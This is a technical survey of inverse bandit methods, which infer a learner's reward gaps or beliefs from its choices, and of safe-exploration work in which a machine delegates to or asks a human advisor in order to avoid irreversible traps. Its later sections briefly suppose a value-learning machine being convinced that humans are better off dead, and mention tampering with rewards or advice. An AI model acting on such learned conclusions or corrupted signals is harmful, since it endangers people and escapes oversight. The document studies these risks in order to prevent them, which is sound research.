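In the inverse bandit, the human plays an ordinary bandit for T rounds, and the machine has to estimate every arm's average reward from the sequence of pulls alone. As with comparisons, the choices can reveal only the gaps between these averages. Guo and colleagues therefore give the machine the best arm's average, without telling it which arm that is, so that it can turn the gaps into averages.

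Ranking the arms is much easier than estimating the gaps. A competent learner pulls better arms more often, so the machine can sort the arms by number of pulls.

Guo and colleagues first prove a limit that applies to every learner and every method of estimation. It covers yes/no arms whose averages lie between 0.25 and 0.75. For each poorer arm, there is a second bandit that differs from the first only in that arm's average, and on at least one of the two bandits the expected error is at least

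(1/16) × 1/√(expected number of pulls of that arm),

provided that the human is expected to pull the arm at least once.

Suppose an arm has an average reward of 0.4 in one bandit and 0.4064 in another, and the human pulls it about 2,300 times. The expected total reward is about 15 higher in the second bandit, but chance alone typically moves the total by about 23. Nobody could reliably tell the two arms apart, even with a full list of the rewards. The machine therefore often has to guess, and a wrong guess means an error of at least about half the difference between the two averages. Pulls of the other arms don't help, because in this model they carry no information about this one.

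For 2,300 pulls the limit is about 0.0013. This is a loose limit, since the average of 2,300 yes/no rewards is typically off by about 0.01. But it shrinks at the right rate, because the error of an ordinary average also falls as one over the square root of the number of pulls. For some learners, a machine that sees no rewards can be nearly as accurate as that average.

### Reading a gap from the last pull

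The simplest case is a human who uses successive elimination. After n pulls of an arm, the confidence interval extends √(2 ln T / n) on either side of the arm's observed average. The human drops an arm when its average falls below the highest average by twice that distance.

Just before the human drops an arm, it trails by less than twice the width, since otherwise they would have dropped it already. One pull later, it trails by at least twice the width. A single round of pulls hardly changes the averages or the width, so at that moment the difference between the observed averages must be almost exactly twice the width. The machine can calculate the width from the number of pulls, which gives the estimate

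gap ≈ 2 × √(2 ln T / n), where n is the number of times the human pulled the arm before dropping it.

In the running example, where the true gap is 0.2, suppose the human plays 100,000 rounds and drops the worse arm after 2,303 pulls. The natural logarithm of 100,000 is about 11.5, so the width is √(23.03/2,303), or 0.1, and the estimated gap is 0.2. If the human had dropped the arm after 576 pulls, the estimate would have been 0.4.

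The machine can now infer the difference between the human's two observed averages to within about 0.001. Most of the remaining error comes from the gap between the observed averages and the true ones. With 2,303 pulls of each arm, the observed difference is typically off by about 0.014. An error of that size makes the human drop the arm about 330 pulls earlier or later, which shifts the machine's estimate by the same 0.014.

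The method fails for very small gaps. With two arms and 100,000 rounds, the human can pull each arm at most 50,000 times, which is too few to eliminate an arm that trails by less than about 0.04.

### The version for upper confidence bounds

A human who uses the upper confidence bound method always pulls the arm whose confidence interval has the highest upper bound, and never drops an arm for good. The machine takes the arm with the most pulls to be the best one. It looks for the last pull of the poor arm that is followed by a pull of the best arm.

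When the human pulled the poor arm, the top of its interval was at least as high as the top of the best arm's interval. The difference between the two averages was then at most the difference between the two widths. When the human went back to the best arm, the order of the tops had reversed, so the difference between the averages was at least the difference between the widths. Little changed between these two moments, and the estimate is therefore

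gap ≈ width of the poor arm's interval − width of the best arm's interval.

In the running example, the human pulls the worse arm about 500 times in 100,000 rounds. The worse arm's interval is then about 0.215 wide, and the better arm's, after more than 99,000 pulls, is about 0.015 wide, a difference of 0.2.

Guo and colleagues prove that for both kinds of learner the expected error is at most of order √(ln(n√K)/n), where n is now the expected number of pulls of the arm and K is the number of arms. Apart from the logarithm, this upper bound matches the lower bound. The theorem requires a long enough record, at least about 15,400 rounds in the running example.

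To estimate the gaps correctly, the machine needs the human's exact rule, including the constant in the confidence width. If the human's intervals are 1.5 times as wide as the machine assumes, the machine will estimate a gap of 0.2 as 0.13. But all the gaps shrink by the same factor, so the machine can still infer that one arm's gap is twice another's.

### Better learners are harder to read

With two arms, the number of pulls of the worse arm equals the regret divided by the gap, so the limits on the error can be rewritten in terms of regret. Up to constants and logarithms, the best achievable error is

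√(gap / regret).

Halving the machine's error takes four times as much regret. The human wants to stop pulling the worse arm as soon as possible, but each further pull would make the machine's estimate more precise.

This restriction is severe when the human learns well, because with logarithmic regret the number of pulls of the worse arm grows only as ln T. In the elimination example, the typical error is 0.014 after 100,000 rounds. To halve it, ln T would have to quadruple, which would take a record of 10²⁰ rounds. The estimate is consistent, since its error falls to zero as T grows, but its precision hardly improves after the first few thousand rounds.

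Guo and colleagues also study learners who explore more than they need to. They replace ln T in the confidence width with (T^α − 1)/α, where α is between 0 and 1. This expression approaches ln T as α approaches zero. A larger α widens the intervals, so the human takes longer to give up on an arm, and regret grows as T^α.

The table compares four humans who play the running example for 100,000 rounds. The figures assume that the observed averages equal the true ones whenever the human makes a decision. The last column gives the typical error caused by randomness in the rewards.

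| The human's rule | Pulls of the worse arm | Human's regret | Typical error in the machine's estimate of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bounds | 500 | 100 | 0.022 |
| Successive elimination | 2,300 | 460 | 0.014 |
| Successive elimination, α = 0.25 | 13,400 | 2,700 | 0.006 |
| Explore, then commit | 1,080 | 215 | no estimate possible |

The human in the last row pulls arms at random for about T^(2/3) rounds, here about 2,150, and from then on pulls the arm with the higher average. This explore-then-commit strategy is no-regret, because its total regret grows only as T^(2/3). But the human explores for the same number of rounds whether the gap is 0.2 or 0.4, and almost certainly commits to the better arm in either case. The choices look the same for both gaps, so the machine can infer which arm is better but not by how much.

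This human has more than twice the regret of the one who uses upper confidence bounds, but the machine learns nothing about the gap between rewards. A good estimate requires regret, but it also requires the human to stop exploring at a time that depends on the rewards. Guo and colleagues conclude that no method can recover reward sizes from every no-regret learner, though a machine with a more modest aim can still learn something useful from one.

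For many good learners, pull counts alone give the gaps only up to a constant factor that depends on the human's rule. The number of pulls n of a poor arm is roughly a constant times ln T / gap², so the estimated gap is C√(ln T / n). The constant C is √8 for successive elimination and close to √2 for upper confidence bounds.

Suppose the machine uses the constant √8 but the human uses upper confidence bounds. After 100,000 rounds, with 500 pulls of the worse arm, the machine estimates a gap of 0.43. Over more rounds, n grows in proportion to ln T, so their ratio converges and the estimate approaches 0.4, twice the true gap. The estimator is therefore inconsistent, and more data won't correct the error unless the machine happens to use the right constant. Guo and colleagues note that this constant can also differ from arm to arm.

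### Simulations, batteries and genes

Guo and colleagues simulated a two-armed bandit with average rewards of 1 and 0.5 and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. They ran both kinds of learner with α = 0.15 and α = 0.25 for 500 to 5,000 rounds. The learner that explored more had higher regret, and the machine estimated the arms' rewards more accurately from its choices. When they plotted squared error against regret instead of the number of rounds, the curves for the two values of α coincided. Doubling the regret roughly halved the squared error, as the formula predicts.

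With four arms, the machine's error was largest for the arms with the largest gaps, because the human soon stops pulling a very poor arm and leaves the machine less data about it. As a fraction of the gap, the error is roughly the same across arms. An elimination learner pulls an arm a number of times proportional to 1/gap², so the typical error is proportional to the gap. In the running example, it is about 7% of the gap whether the gap is 0.1 or 0.2.

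Guo and colleagues then turned to battery charging. Engineers had looked for the charging protocol that makes a battery last longest, and each protocol can be treated as an arm whose reward is the battery's lifetime. Someone who sees only the order of the tests could use the inverse bandit to estimate the lifetimes under all the protocols without repeating the experiments. Guo and colleagues took 20 of the 224 protocols in the data and fitted a normal distribution to each one's lifetimes, using real experiments and physical simulations. They then used an upper-confidence-bound algorithm to search for the best protocol.

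The estimates for the sampled protocols improved as the search went on. One protocol gave similar lifetimes in two temperature settings, but the algorithm estimated its lifetime more accurately in the setting where all the protocols performed about equally well. There the protocol was closer to the best one, so the algorithm tested it more often.

A similar test used data on fruit-fly genes that affect the replication of the influenza virus. The machine's error for one particular gene hardly changed when the number of genes in the search rose from 100 to 400.

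These tests confirm the theory under favourable conditions. In each, an algorithm did the exploring, and the machine knew the algorithm's rule. Some of the battery runs also used 25,000 to 70,000 simulated tests, far more than any laboratory could carry out.

### Options that share attributes

The slow progress over long records comes partly from assuming that the options are unrelated. *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) studies options with d attributes, where the reward depends on d unknown weights. The human in this study uses phased elimination. In each phase, they try some of the remaining options, estimate the weights, and drop the options that appear to fall short of the best by more than a threshold, which halves with each phase.

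An option that survives until the last phase must be nearly as good as the best, and one that the human drops in that phase must be worse than the best by roughly the threshold. The machine picks d such options that differ as much as possible, assigns each a reward slightly below the best option's, and solves for the weights.

The error is of order T^(−(ω−1)/(2ω)), where ω > 1 describes how smoothly the options are spread around the best one. For ω = 2 this is T^(−1/4), and for large ω it approaches T^(−1/2), which Guha and colleagues prove is the best possible rate. Both are much faster than the 1/√(ln T) rate for unrelated arms. The human spends most of the record distinguishing nearly tied options, and because the options share attributes, the machine can also use these late, precise comparisons to learn about options the human dropped early.

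In simulations with 4,000 options on a sphere, the machine's estimate of the weights was off by 1% with three attributes and 28% with eight, while the human's own estimate was off by 0.2% and 114%. With eight attributes, the errors on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset were 50% for the machine and 46% for the simulated human, and the errors on music reviews from Amazon were 40% and 59%. The machine can do better than the human it watches, probably because Guha and colleagues tell it which option is best and what reward that option gives. They also assume that there are enough options near the best one and that the human follows phased elimination exactly.

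When the options change from round to round, a machine can even infer preferences without using the human's exploration. Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, treat the human's early choices as noise and discard them, then search for weights that reproduce as many of the later choices as possible. Their method assumes that after the early period the human chooses the best option more than half the time in every situation, but it doesn't require a model of how the human explores.

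The machine's average loss on a new menu provably falls roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of rounds in the record. In simulations with 50 attributes, 200 options and up to 10,000 rounds, a machine that kept the whole record was consistently less accurate than the human at estimating the weights. The error was lowest when the machine discarded an intermediate share of the record. With the best cut-off, which the experimenters could find only in hindsight, the machine was about as accurate as the human. A simple rule that discards the first N^0.9 rounds, or about 4,000 out of 10,000, did badly on short records but came close to the best cut-off on long ones.

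Discarding the exploration works here because each new menu offers different options, so even a perfect chooser's choices keep providing information about the weights. With a fixed set of unrelated arms, the later choices are nearly all the same arm, and a machine that kept only those would lose everything it could have learned about the gaps. Kong and colleagues also have an easier task, because their machine only has to choose well on new menus, not recover the size of each reward.

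### Recovering beliefs instead of rewards

The estimators of Guo and colleagues depend on a sharp moment when the human gives up on an arm. People who choose with some randomness may have no such moment, and Guo and colleagues leave random learners to future work. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, use the randomness as the source of information. They also change what the machine recovers, from the true gaps to the gaps that the human currently believes in, which may be wrong.

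Suppose that the human holds an estimate μ of each arm's average, with an uncertainty σ that shrinks as they pull the arm. With Thompson sampling, they would choose each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given these beliefs. No simple formula turns such probabilities back into estimates when there are more than two arms. Petriconi and colleagues therefore start from a similar rule that is easy to reverse:

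probability of choosing arm a = v((μₐ − κ)/σₐ).

Here v is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, such as the cumulative normal distribution, and κ is a threshold shared by all arms and set so that the probabilities add up to 1. An arm gets a high probability if its estimate is high. An arm with an estimate below the threshold gets a higher probability if the human is unsure about it, so the rule leads the human to explore.

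The machine infers the human's believed gap between an arm and a reference arm from the human's choices. The reference is the arm with the most pulls over the whole record.

1. The machine estimates the probabilities with which the human currently chooses the two arms.
2. It applies the inverse of v to each probability. This gives a number z for each arm, equal to (μ − κ)/σ.
3. It calculates each σ from the number of pulls so far. If the human's initial beliefs about the arms are independent, 1/σ² = 1/(initial variance) + pulls/(noise variance).
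4. The believed gap is z × σ for the reference arm minus z × σ for the other arm. The unknown threshold κ cancels out.

This calculation doesn't use the rewards. They affect the human's estimates, but the uncertainty depends only on how often the human has pulled each arm, which the machine can count.

For example, suppose there are two arms, and the initial variance and the noise variance are both 1. The human has pulled arm A 15 times and arm B 3 times, so the uncertainties are 0.25 and 0.5. The human now chooses A 80% of the time. With the normal distribution as v, the z values are 0.84 and −0.84, and the believed gap is 0.84 × (0.25 + 0.5), or about 0.63.

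### Why near-certain choices are hard to invert

The calculation becomes unstable when the human is almost sure which arm to choose. If the human in the example chose A 99% of the time, the believed gap would be about 1.74, and at 99.9% it would be about 2.32. An error of 0.009 in the estimated probability therefore changes the inferred gap by more than half a unit of reward here, compared with only about 0.02 at 80%.

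This is because v is almost flat near 0 and 1, so very different beliefs produce almost the same behaviour. The same problem arises when comparing language-model answers if one answer nearly always wins.

Petriconi and colleagues therefore restrict the method to "relevant rounds", in which the human pulls an arm other than the reference and each of the two arms has a probability of at least γ of being chosen. A high γ makes the calculation more stable but leaves fewer rounds. As the human settles on one arm, relevant rounds become rare and eventually stop.

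Their main guarantee limits the average error over all rounds, counting irrelevant rounds as zero. The guaranteed error falls as the record grows, but this is partly because the machine attempts fewer and fewer estimates. In their simulations, the error on the relevant rounds levelled off while the average over all rounds kept falling.

### What the machine still has to know

Petriconi and colleagues do not require an exact description of the human's algorithm, but the machine still needs a function v that roughly fits the human, the human's initial uncertainty about the arms, and the amount of noise in the rewards. It also needs the human's choice probabilities, although it sees only one choice per round.

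One way to estimate the probabilities is to assume that the human chooses in batches and updates their beliefs only between batches. The share of choices that go to each arm within a batch then estimates the probability of choosing that arm. With four arms and 20,000 rounds in batches of 1,000, all the estimates are within about 0.064 of the true probabilities, with 95% confidence. The guarantee requires γ to be above 0.127. Batches of 500 raise this threshold to 0.187, and batches of 2,000 lower it to 0.086. Larger batches make the machine's estimates more precise, but they slow the human's learning, and few people would make 1,000 choices before reconsidering.

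Alternatively, the machine can use a moving window of the human's last 20, 50 or 100 choices. This needs no batches, but the probabilities may change within the window, and the result has no guarantee. In simulations, the error of these estimates generally shrank as the human's behaviour settled.

The assumed rule may also be wrong. If the human in the example really uses Thompson sampling, an exact calculation for two arms shows that an 80% preference for A means a believed gap of 0.47, not 0.63. Petriconi and colleagues bound the effect of such a mismatch in terms of how far the human's choice probabilities and estimates differ from those of the assumed rule.

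### Experiments with belief recovery

The main simulations used four arms with averages of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 and a noise variance of 1. When the machine knew the choice probabilities exactly and assumed the right rule, it recovered the beliefs up to rounding error. When it estimated the probabilities from batches of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 choices, larger batches generally reduced the error.

Petriconi and colleagues also applied the method to learners that follow other rules, including Thompson sampling and two other randomised bandit algorithms. The machine again knew the exact choice probabilities. Thompson sampling stayed fairly close to the assumed rule, while the other two algorithms deviated more, especially when there were many arms. Using the wrong function v led to bounded errors.

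These results come from favourable cases. The experiments kept only the runs in which the mismatch was small enough for the theorem to apply, and they set γ to 0.4. At that setting, the human must choose each arm at least 40% of the time, so the machine infers the human's beliefs only when the human is nearly undecided between the two arms. In the two-arm example, the largest believed gap the machine could recover under this condition is about 0.19.

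Even a perfect reading of the human's beliefs would include their mistakes. If a run of bad luck has convinced someone that the better arm is worse, the machine will recover that mistaken belief. But it will also have calculated how uncertain the human is about each arm, so it could distinguish an arm they have tried many times and rejected from one they have barely tried, and suggest trying the second again.

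The same information could be used against the person. Petriconi and colleagues point out that recovered gaps may expose sensitive preferences, and they leave open how to protect people from an observer who sees only their choices.

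## When mistakes cannot be undone, the machine should ask before it explores

A machine that tracks which options a person has barely tried can suggest trying one of them again. The suggestion is harmless if the person can go back afterwards, but some options can't be undone once tried.

### Why trying everything fails

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) calls a state a trap if, once the machine reaches it, regret grows in proportion to time whatever the machine does. Suppose the running example has a third action that destroys the machine, so that every later reward is 0, and the machine explores with probability 1/t in round t by choosing among the three actions at random. This schedule is consistent in an ordinary bandit because it tries every action infinitely often, but for the same reason the machine here is certain to destroy itself eventually. It has about a 97% chance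 of doing so within 10,000 rounds, and its expected regret over those rounds is about 5,700 out of the 6,000 total reward that the best arm would give.

Exploring less does not solve the problem. Even if the machine explores in round t with probability only 1/t², it has a 46% chance of destroying itself, which adds an average of 0.28 to its regret per round forever. Any fixed chance of falling into a trap makes expected regret keep growing at a constant rate. If the chance is only 1%, the expected regret is 60 over 10,000 rounds and 6,000 over a million.

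The machine should never try the third action, but it cannot know that in advance. Kosoy shows this with two environments. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 per round, while action b leads to a state that gives 0 forever. In the other, the roles are swapped. If the machine starts with b with probability p, its expected regret over T rounds is pT in the first environment and (1 − p)T in the second. In at least one of them, it therefore loses an expected half or more of the reward it could have collected. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025).

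Most regret bounds avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps, or that someone resets the machine at regular intervals. Others compare the machine only with the best it could still do from its current state. By that standard, a machine that has just destroyed itself incurs no further regret, because nothing it could do would help. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed to keep this kind of regret low across sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

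### Delegating to an advisor who knows the reward

The machine can escape the dilemma if someone else already knows where the traps are. In Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the machine either acts or delegates to an advisor in each round. If it delegates, the advisor acts, and the machine sees the action and what happens next. Only the advisor sees the reward. The machine starts with a list of hypotheses about the environment, the reward and the advisor's behaviour, and updates their probabilities as it observes. This is a kind of assistance game. Earlier machines asked for demonstrations to learn faster, and this one also delegates to stay safe.

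The advisor may make mistakes, but serious mistakes must be much rarer than minor ones. A Boltzmann-rational advisor meets this condition if they judge each action by its effect over the whole planning horizon. In Kosoy's example, one action gives a reward of 1 per round, another gives 0, and a third is a trap that leaves the reward at 0 forever. Suppose the horizon is 1,000 rounds and the advisor's constant is 1 per unit of reward. The advisor then picks the rewarding action 2.7 times as often as the useless one, or in 73% of rounds. The trap loses about 1,000 units of reward, so the odds of choosing it are about e^(−1000), or practically zero.

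To decide whether to delegate, the machine calculates how much of the total attainable value it can expect to lose by taking each action, given its current beliefs. It acts if the expected loss of some action is below

1 / (β × t^(1/3)),

where t is the horizon and β is the advisor's Boltzmann constant per unit of total value. In the example, β is 1,000 and the threshold is 0.0001 of the total value. Taking the useless action once loses 0.001 of the total, and falling into the trap loses all of it. The machine therefore accepts up to a 10% chance that its choice is useless, but only a 0.01% chance that it is a trap.

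Kosoy shows that over a horizon of t rounds, the machine delegates on the order of t^(2/3) times, or 100 times in 1,000 rounds if we ignore constants. In the example, it watches which action the advisor picks most often and takes that action from then on. Its regret is also of order t^(2/3), so its average loss per round approaches zero as the horizon grows.

A reader of the post explained where the exponent comes from. Over about t rounds of acting alone, the machine loses at most t times the threshold, or t^(2/3)/β of the total value. The advisor sometimes chooses badly, so each delegation loses about 1/β, and t^(2/3) delegations also lose about t^(2/3)/β. A lower threshold would reduce the loss from acting alone but increase the loss from delegating. If the advisor's constant per unit of reward is fixed, β is proportional to t, and converting the loss from a share of total value back to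 reward gives about t^(2/3).

The theorem allows less reliable advisors, as long as β grows faster than t^(2/3). If β were exactly t^(2/3), which is 100 for a horizon of 1,000, the advisor would pick the paying action 52.5% of the time and the useless one otherwise. After 100 delegations, the advisor's more frequent choice would be the right one only about 69% of the time, and longer horizons would not improve this.

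Even so, Kosoy describes the assumption about the advisor as quite strong. In every situation, the best action must be the advisor's most likely choice, so the advisor must know the environment as well as the reward. Kosoy also proves a version for advisors who have only beliefs about the environment. If the machine trusts that these beliefs are well calibrated, it does about as well as anyone could by acting on them, but it may still fall into a trap the advisor does not know about.

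### An advisor who is merely sane

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) assumes much less about the advisor. A sane advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap, and in every situation takes an action that is best in the long run with probability greater than ε. They may take some other safe action most of the time. In an ordinary bandit, which has no traps, someone who picks arms at random is sane.

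With such an advisor, the machine cannot work out what is best from which action is most frequent. Kosoy therefore lets it see the reward. The machine uses the advisor's choices to learn what is safe and the rewards to learn what is good. In the 2019 paper, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The machine starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each covering both the environment and the advisor's behaviour.
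2. It divides time into intervals. At the start of each one, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it, as in Thompson sampling.
3. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action must be safe, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise, the machine delegates.
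4. It updates its beliefs and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

In the two environments with swapped actions, the machine at first has no action that the advisor would take under both hypotheses, so it delegates. The advisor takes action a, which would be a trap in the second environment, so the machine discards that hypothesis and takes a from then on. Delegating once reduces the regret from at least half of the attainable reward to zero.

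The machine generally asks few questions, because each delegation provides information of at least order ηε. Its initial uncertainty is ln N, so it delegates at most about ln N/(ηε) times. For a horizon of n rounds, Kosoy sets η to order n^(−1/4), which gives delegations of order n^(1/4) and regret of order n^(3/4). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 32 delegations and a regret of about 32,000. The machine that saw no rewards had a lower regret, of order n^(2/3), or 10,000, but it delegated 10,000 times and needed a much better advisor.

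The regret bound has large constants. It is proportional to N^(3/2), and with ten hypotheses, three actions and ε = 0.1, it is no better than the trivial bound until the horizon exceeds about 30 million rounds. Even this calculation leaves out a further constant and the losses from ordinary mistakes. The theorem also covers only environments with a finite number of states.

Kosoy considers it unrealistic to assume that a human can already avoid every catastrophe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Kosoy was a research associate, published a summary, *New paper* (2019), that mentions a variant in which the machine can prevent catastrophes that the advisor could not prevent alone. Another extension covers corruption, meaning tampering with the reward or the advice. If the advisor never leads the machine into a corrupt state, the machine learns to avoid such states the same way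 it avoids traps.

### A separate guarantee for each horizon

A reader called Tom challenged the first of these results, asking how the regret could be sublinear. Tom argued that a Boltzmann-rational advisor takes every action with some positive probability, including the one that leads into the trap, so a machine that relies on this advisor has a positive chance of falling in. Any fixed chance of this makes regret grow linearly with time.

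Kosoy replied that the theorem describes a family of policies, one for each horizon t, while Tom was thinking of an anytime guarantee, in which one policy runs forever and its regret must grow slowly at every point. A longer horizon makes both the advisor and the machine more careful, so the chance p(t) of falling into a trap shrinks as t grows. The expected loss from traps is about p(t) × t, which grows more slowly than t.

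The threshold η in the later algorithm has the same effect. With two hypotheses, the machine discards the true one with probability at most η. Suppose this probability is exactly n^(−1/4), where n is the horizon in rounds, and that the mistake always leads straight into a trap. For a horizon of 10,000 rounds, the chance is 10% and the expected loss is 1,000, or 0.1 per round. For 100 million rounds, the chance is 1% and the expected loss is 0.01 per round. But if someone builds the machine for 10,000 rounds and leaves it running for 100 million, the chance stays at 10% and the expected loss at 0.1 per round.

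In ordinary bandits, it matters little whether the machine knows in advance how long it will run. A machine designed for a known number of rounds can restart with a horizon twice as long whenever it runs out of time, and its regret grows at nearly the same rate. This method fails when there are traps, because a machine that falls into one during the first short period can never get out. The guarantee is therefore useful to someone who can decide in advance how long the machine will run, but it does not show that one machine can operate safely forever.

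Tom also asked why the machine should not delegate every time. The advisor in Kosoy's example might earn only slightly more than half of the attainable reward, whereas the machine eventually earns nearly all of it. A small enough chance of a trap is also worth taking without asking, because the loss from a trap is at most the total attainable value.

### Reachable states and safety in the limit

One step in Kosoy's proof of the merely-sane result discards the states that the machine cannot reach from its starting point. Michael Cohen, who also works on cautious learning machines, objected that this might leave only one state, and that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic environments, in which the machine can get from any state to any other. If so, the theorem would not cover the traps it was meant to handle.

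The objection seems mistaken, because removing states that the machine could never enter does not remove any danger. The machine can reach a trap from the start but cannot return. In Kosoy's two-environment example, the machine can reach both states, so the proof would discard neither, yet the environment is not ergodic.

Returning to a good state is still a serious difficulty outside small, finite environments. In the discussion of Cohen's *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* (2019), a commenter who is apparently Kosoy concedes that going beyond finite environments causes problems, and suggests assuming that the advisor always stays within a limited travelling time of the best course. Another commenter objected that this is usually impossible in the real world. The answer was that most reasonable-looking actions have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption would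 hold approximately, and so would the guarantee. How closely they hold depends on how rare and how harmful the exceptions are, and the commenters did not settle either question.

Cohen argues in a post that nobody can prove a machine that learns human values will be safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. Suppose the machine learns correctly from whatever it observes. Since it could learn almost any values, some sequence of observations would convince it that every human is better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in a computer's memory, and there is a tiny but positive probability that they produce exactly that sequence. In the long run, though, the average share of flipped bits settles at a very low level, which a competent learner should be able to handle, so the machine is still safe in the limit, or asymptotically safe.

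Cohen raises cosmic rays only to argue that designers need some target between certainty and safety in the limit. A commenter proposed, as a target, bounding the probability that the machine is still performing badly at a given time. In another reply, someone pointed out that delegative reinforcement learning already has a guarantee for finite horizons.

These replies seem right about the choice of target. A probability that cannot be exactly zero can still be too small to matter. Safety in the limit, however, is a weak guarantee when mistakes are permanent, because the machine may become safe only after it has fallen into a trap, which is too late to be useful.

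### Imitation with increasingly rare queries

Cohen's later work avoids rewards. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the machine tries to act as a human demonstrator would, in an environment that never resets. The environment can be anything, and the demonstrator may act at random and change over time. The main assumption is that the demonstrator's policy is on the machine's list of candidates, which may be infinite.

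The machine keeps a set of the most probable candidate models of the demonstrator. It sets its probability of taking each action to the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act.

Suppose two candidates remain. Under one, the driver brakes 80% of the time and swerves 20% of the time. Under the other, the driver brakes 60% of the time and swerves 40% of the time. The machine brakes with probability 60%, swerves with probability 20% and asks with the remaining 20%. If either candidate assigns swerving zero probability, the machine never swerves on its own.

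As the candidates come to agree, the machine asks less often. Cohen and colleagues prove that if we cube the probability of asking in each round and add up the cubes over all rounds, the expected total is at most

A × (24/w + 12) / α³,

where A is the number of actions, w is the initial probability of the true candidate, and α determines how many candidates stay in the set. A smaller α keeps more of them. The true candidate stays in the set forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, so α must be much smaller than w.

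The machine can keep asking forever even if the cubes of its query probabilities have a finite sum. If it asked with probability 1/√t in round t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, but it would ask about 200 times in the first 10,000 rounds and never stop. The bound on the sum still implies that the machine asks at most on the order of T^(2/3) times in T rounds.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on an invented travel agency, where an employee chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The machine considered about half a million possible employees. Over 32,768 steps it made about 487 queries, covering roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. The theoretical bound, which limits the sum of cubes to about 2 × 10^50, is so loose here that it would allow a query at every step.

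The method guarantees that events unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator had acted throughout. It has no regret bound because it has no reward. Over T rounds, the total evidence that someone other than the demonstrator is acting, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows at most as T^(2/3), so the average evidence per round goes to zero. The guarantee holds as long as the true candidate stays in the set and the environment responds the same way whoever acts.

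Another theorem limits the probability that the machine will cause an event that the demonstrator would very rarely cause. With two actions, two equally likely candidates, α = 0.05 and 1,000 rounds, however, the theorem gives no protection unless the event's probability under the demonstrator is below roughly 10^(−4,300). If the demonstrator would never cause the event, the machine cannot cause it either, provided that the true candidate remains in the set.

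In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) dispute six published arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction.

### Avoiding catastrophe with a mentor

Requiring the list of candidates to contain the true policy is demanding, and updating all their probabilities can take too much computation. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) relies instead on similarity between situations. In each round, the machine sees an input described by n numbers and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, but the machine never sees these probabilities. The chance of surviving all T rounds is the product of the probabilities for the actions taken. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival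 minus the machine's, and the goal is to bring it to zero.

Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The extra risk of copying it is at most L times the distance between the two situations, for some constant L. They call this local generalization.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections, and each section has its own safe action, unrelated to the others. The machine runs for a million rounds but asks only 1,000 times, so it never asks about at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of those. With L = 1, a wrong action can carry an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the machine takes about 450,000 of them. Its chance of survival is about 0.001%, while the mentor is perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues use this construction to prove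 that any machine that asks in a vanishing share of rounds is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause catastrophe as T grows.

The machine can succeed if the mentor's policy also comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary way, when mistakes are not fatal. The machine gives each policy in the class a weight and then repeats these steps:

1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor and updates the weights according to which policies agree with the mentor's action.
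2. Otherwise, it draws a policy at random, with better-weighted policies more likely, and looks at the action this policy proposes.
3. If the mentor has taken that action on a similar enough input in an earlier query, the machine takes it too. If not, the machine asks.

The weights limit how often the machine makes a mistake, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each mistake is. With one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, the machine makes on the order of 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most about 0.0001 × L, for a total of about 0.01 × L. To achieve this, it asks in about 10% of rounds. These figures leave out constants and logarithms.

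For inputs made up of n numbers, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), again up to logarithms. Both results worsen quickly as n grows. With ten numbers per input and a million rounds, the machine asks in about 72% of rounds, and the bound on the added risk is about 0.5. The share of rounds with queries eventually falls to zero, but the mentor would have to stay available for a very long time.

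A machine that only avoids catastrophe might still achieve very little. Plaut and colleagues ended the paper by asking whether a machine could also earn a high reward in an environment with traps and no resets, while requesting help in a vanishing share of rounds. Their 2025 paper shows that it can, under similar assumptions. They compare the machine's total reward with that of a mentor who starts in the same state and then acts independently. Falling into a trap therefore counts against the machine for as long as the mentor would have stayed out of it.

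Their proof reuses the earlier result by showing that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general must also earn nearly as much as the mentor. Over T rounds, with n numbers per input, the regret grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For one-dimensional inputs this is T^(3/4), the same order as in Kosoy's 2019 result, but the new result allows infinitely many states. With ten numbers per input, reducing the average regret to 0.1 per round takes about 10²² rounds, leaving out constants. Like Kosoy's machine, this one must be given the number of rounds in advance.

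### Matching the human or doing better

The table compares the results by order of growth, leaving out logarithms. T is the number of rounds or the planning horizon, and n is the number of input dimensions.

| Method | Assumption about the human | Queries | Loss | What the machine infers from the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, hidden reward | Best action is the most likely, traps extremely unlikely | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3), compared with the best policy | The reward |
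| Kosoy, visible reward | Never enters a trap, sometimes acts optimally | T^(1/4) | T^(3/4), compared with the best policy | Which actions are safe |
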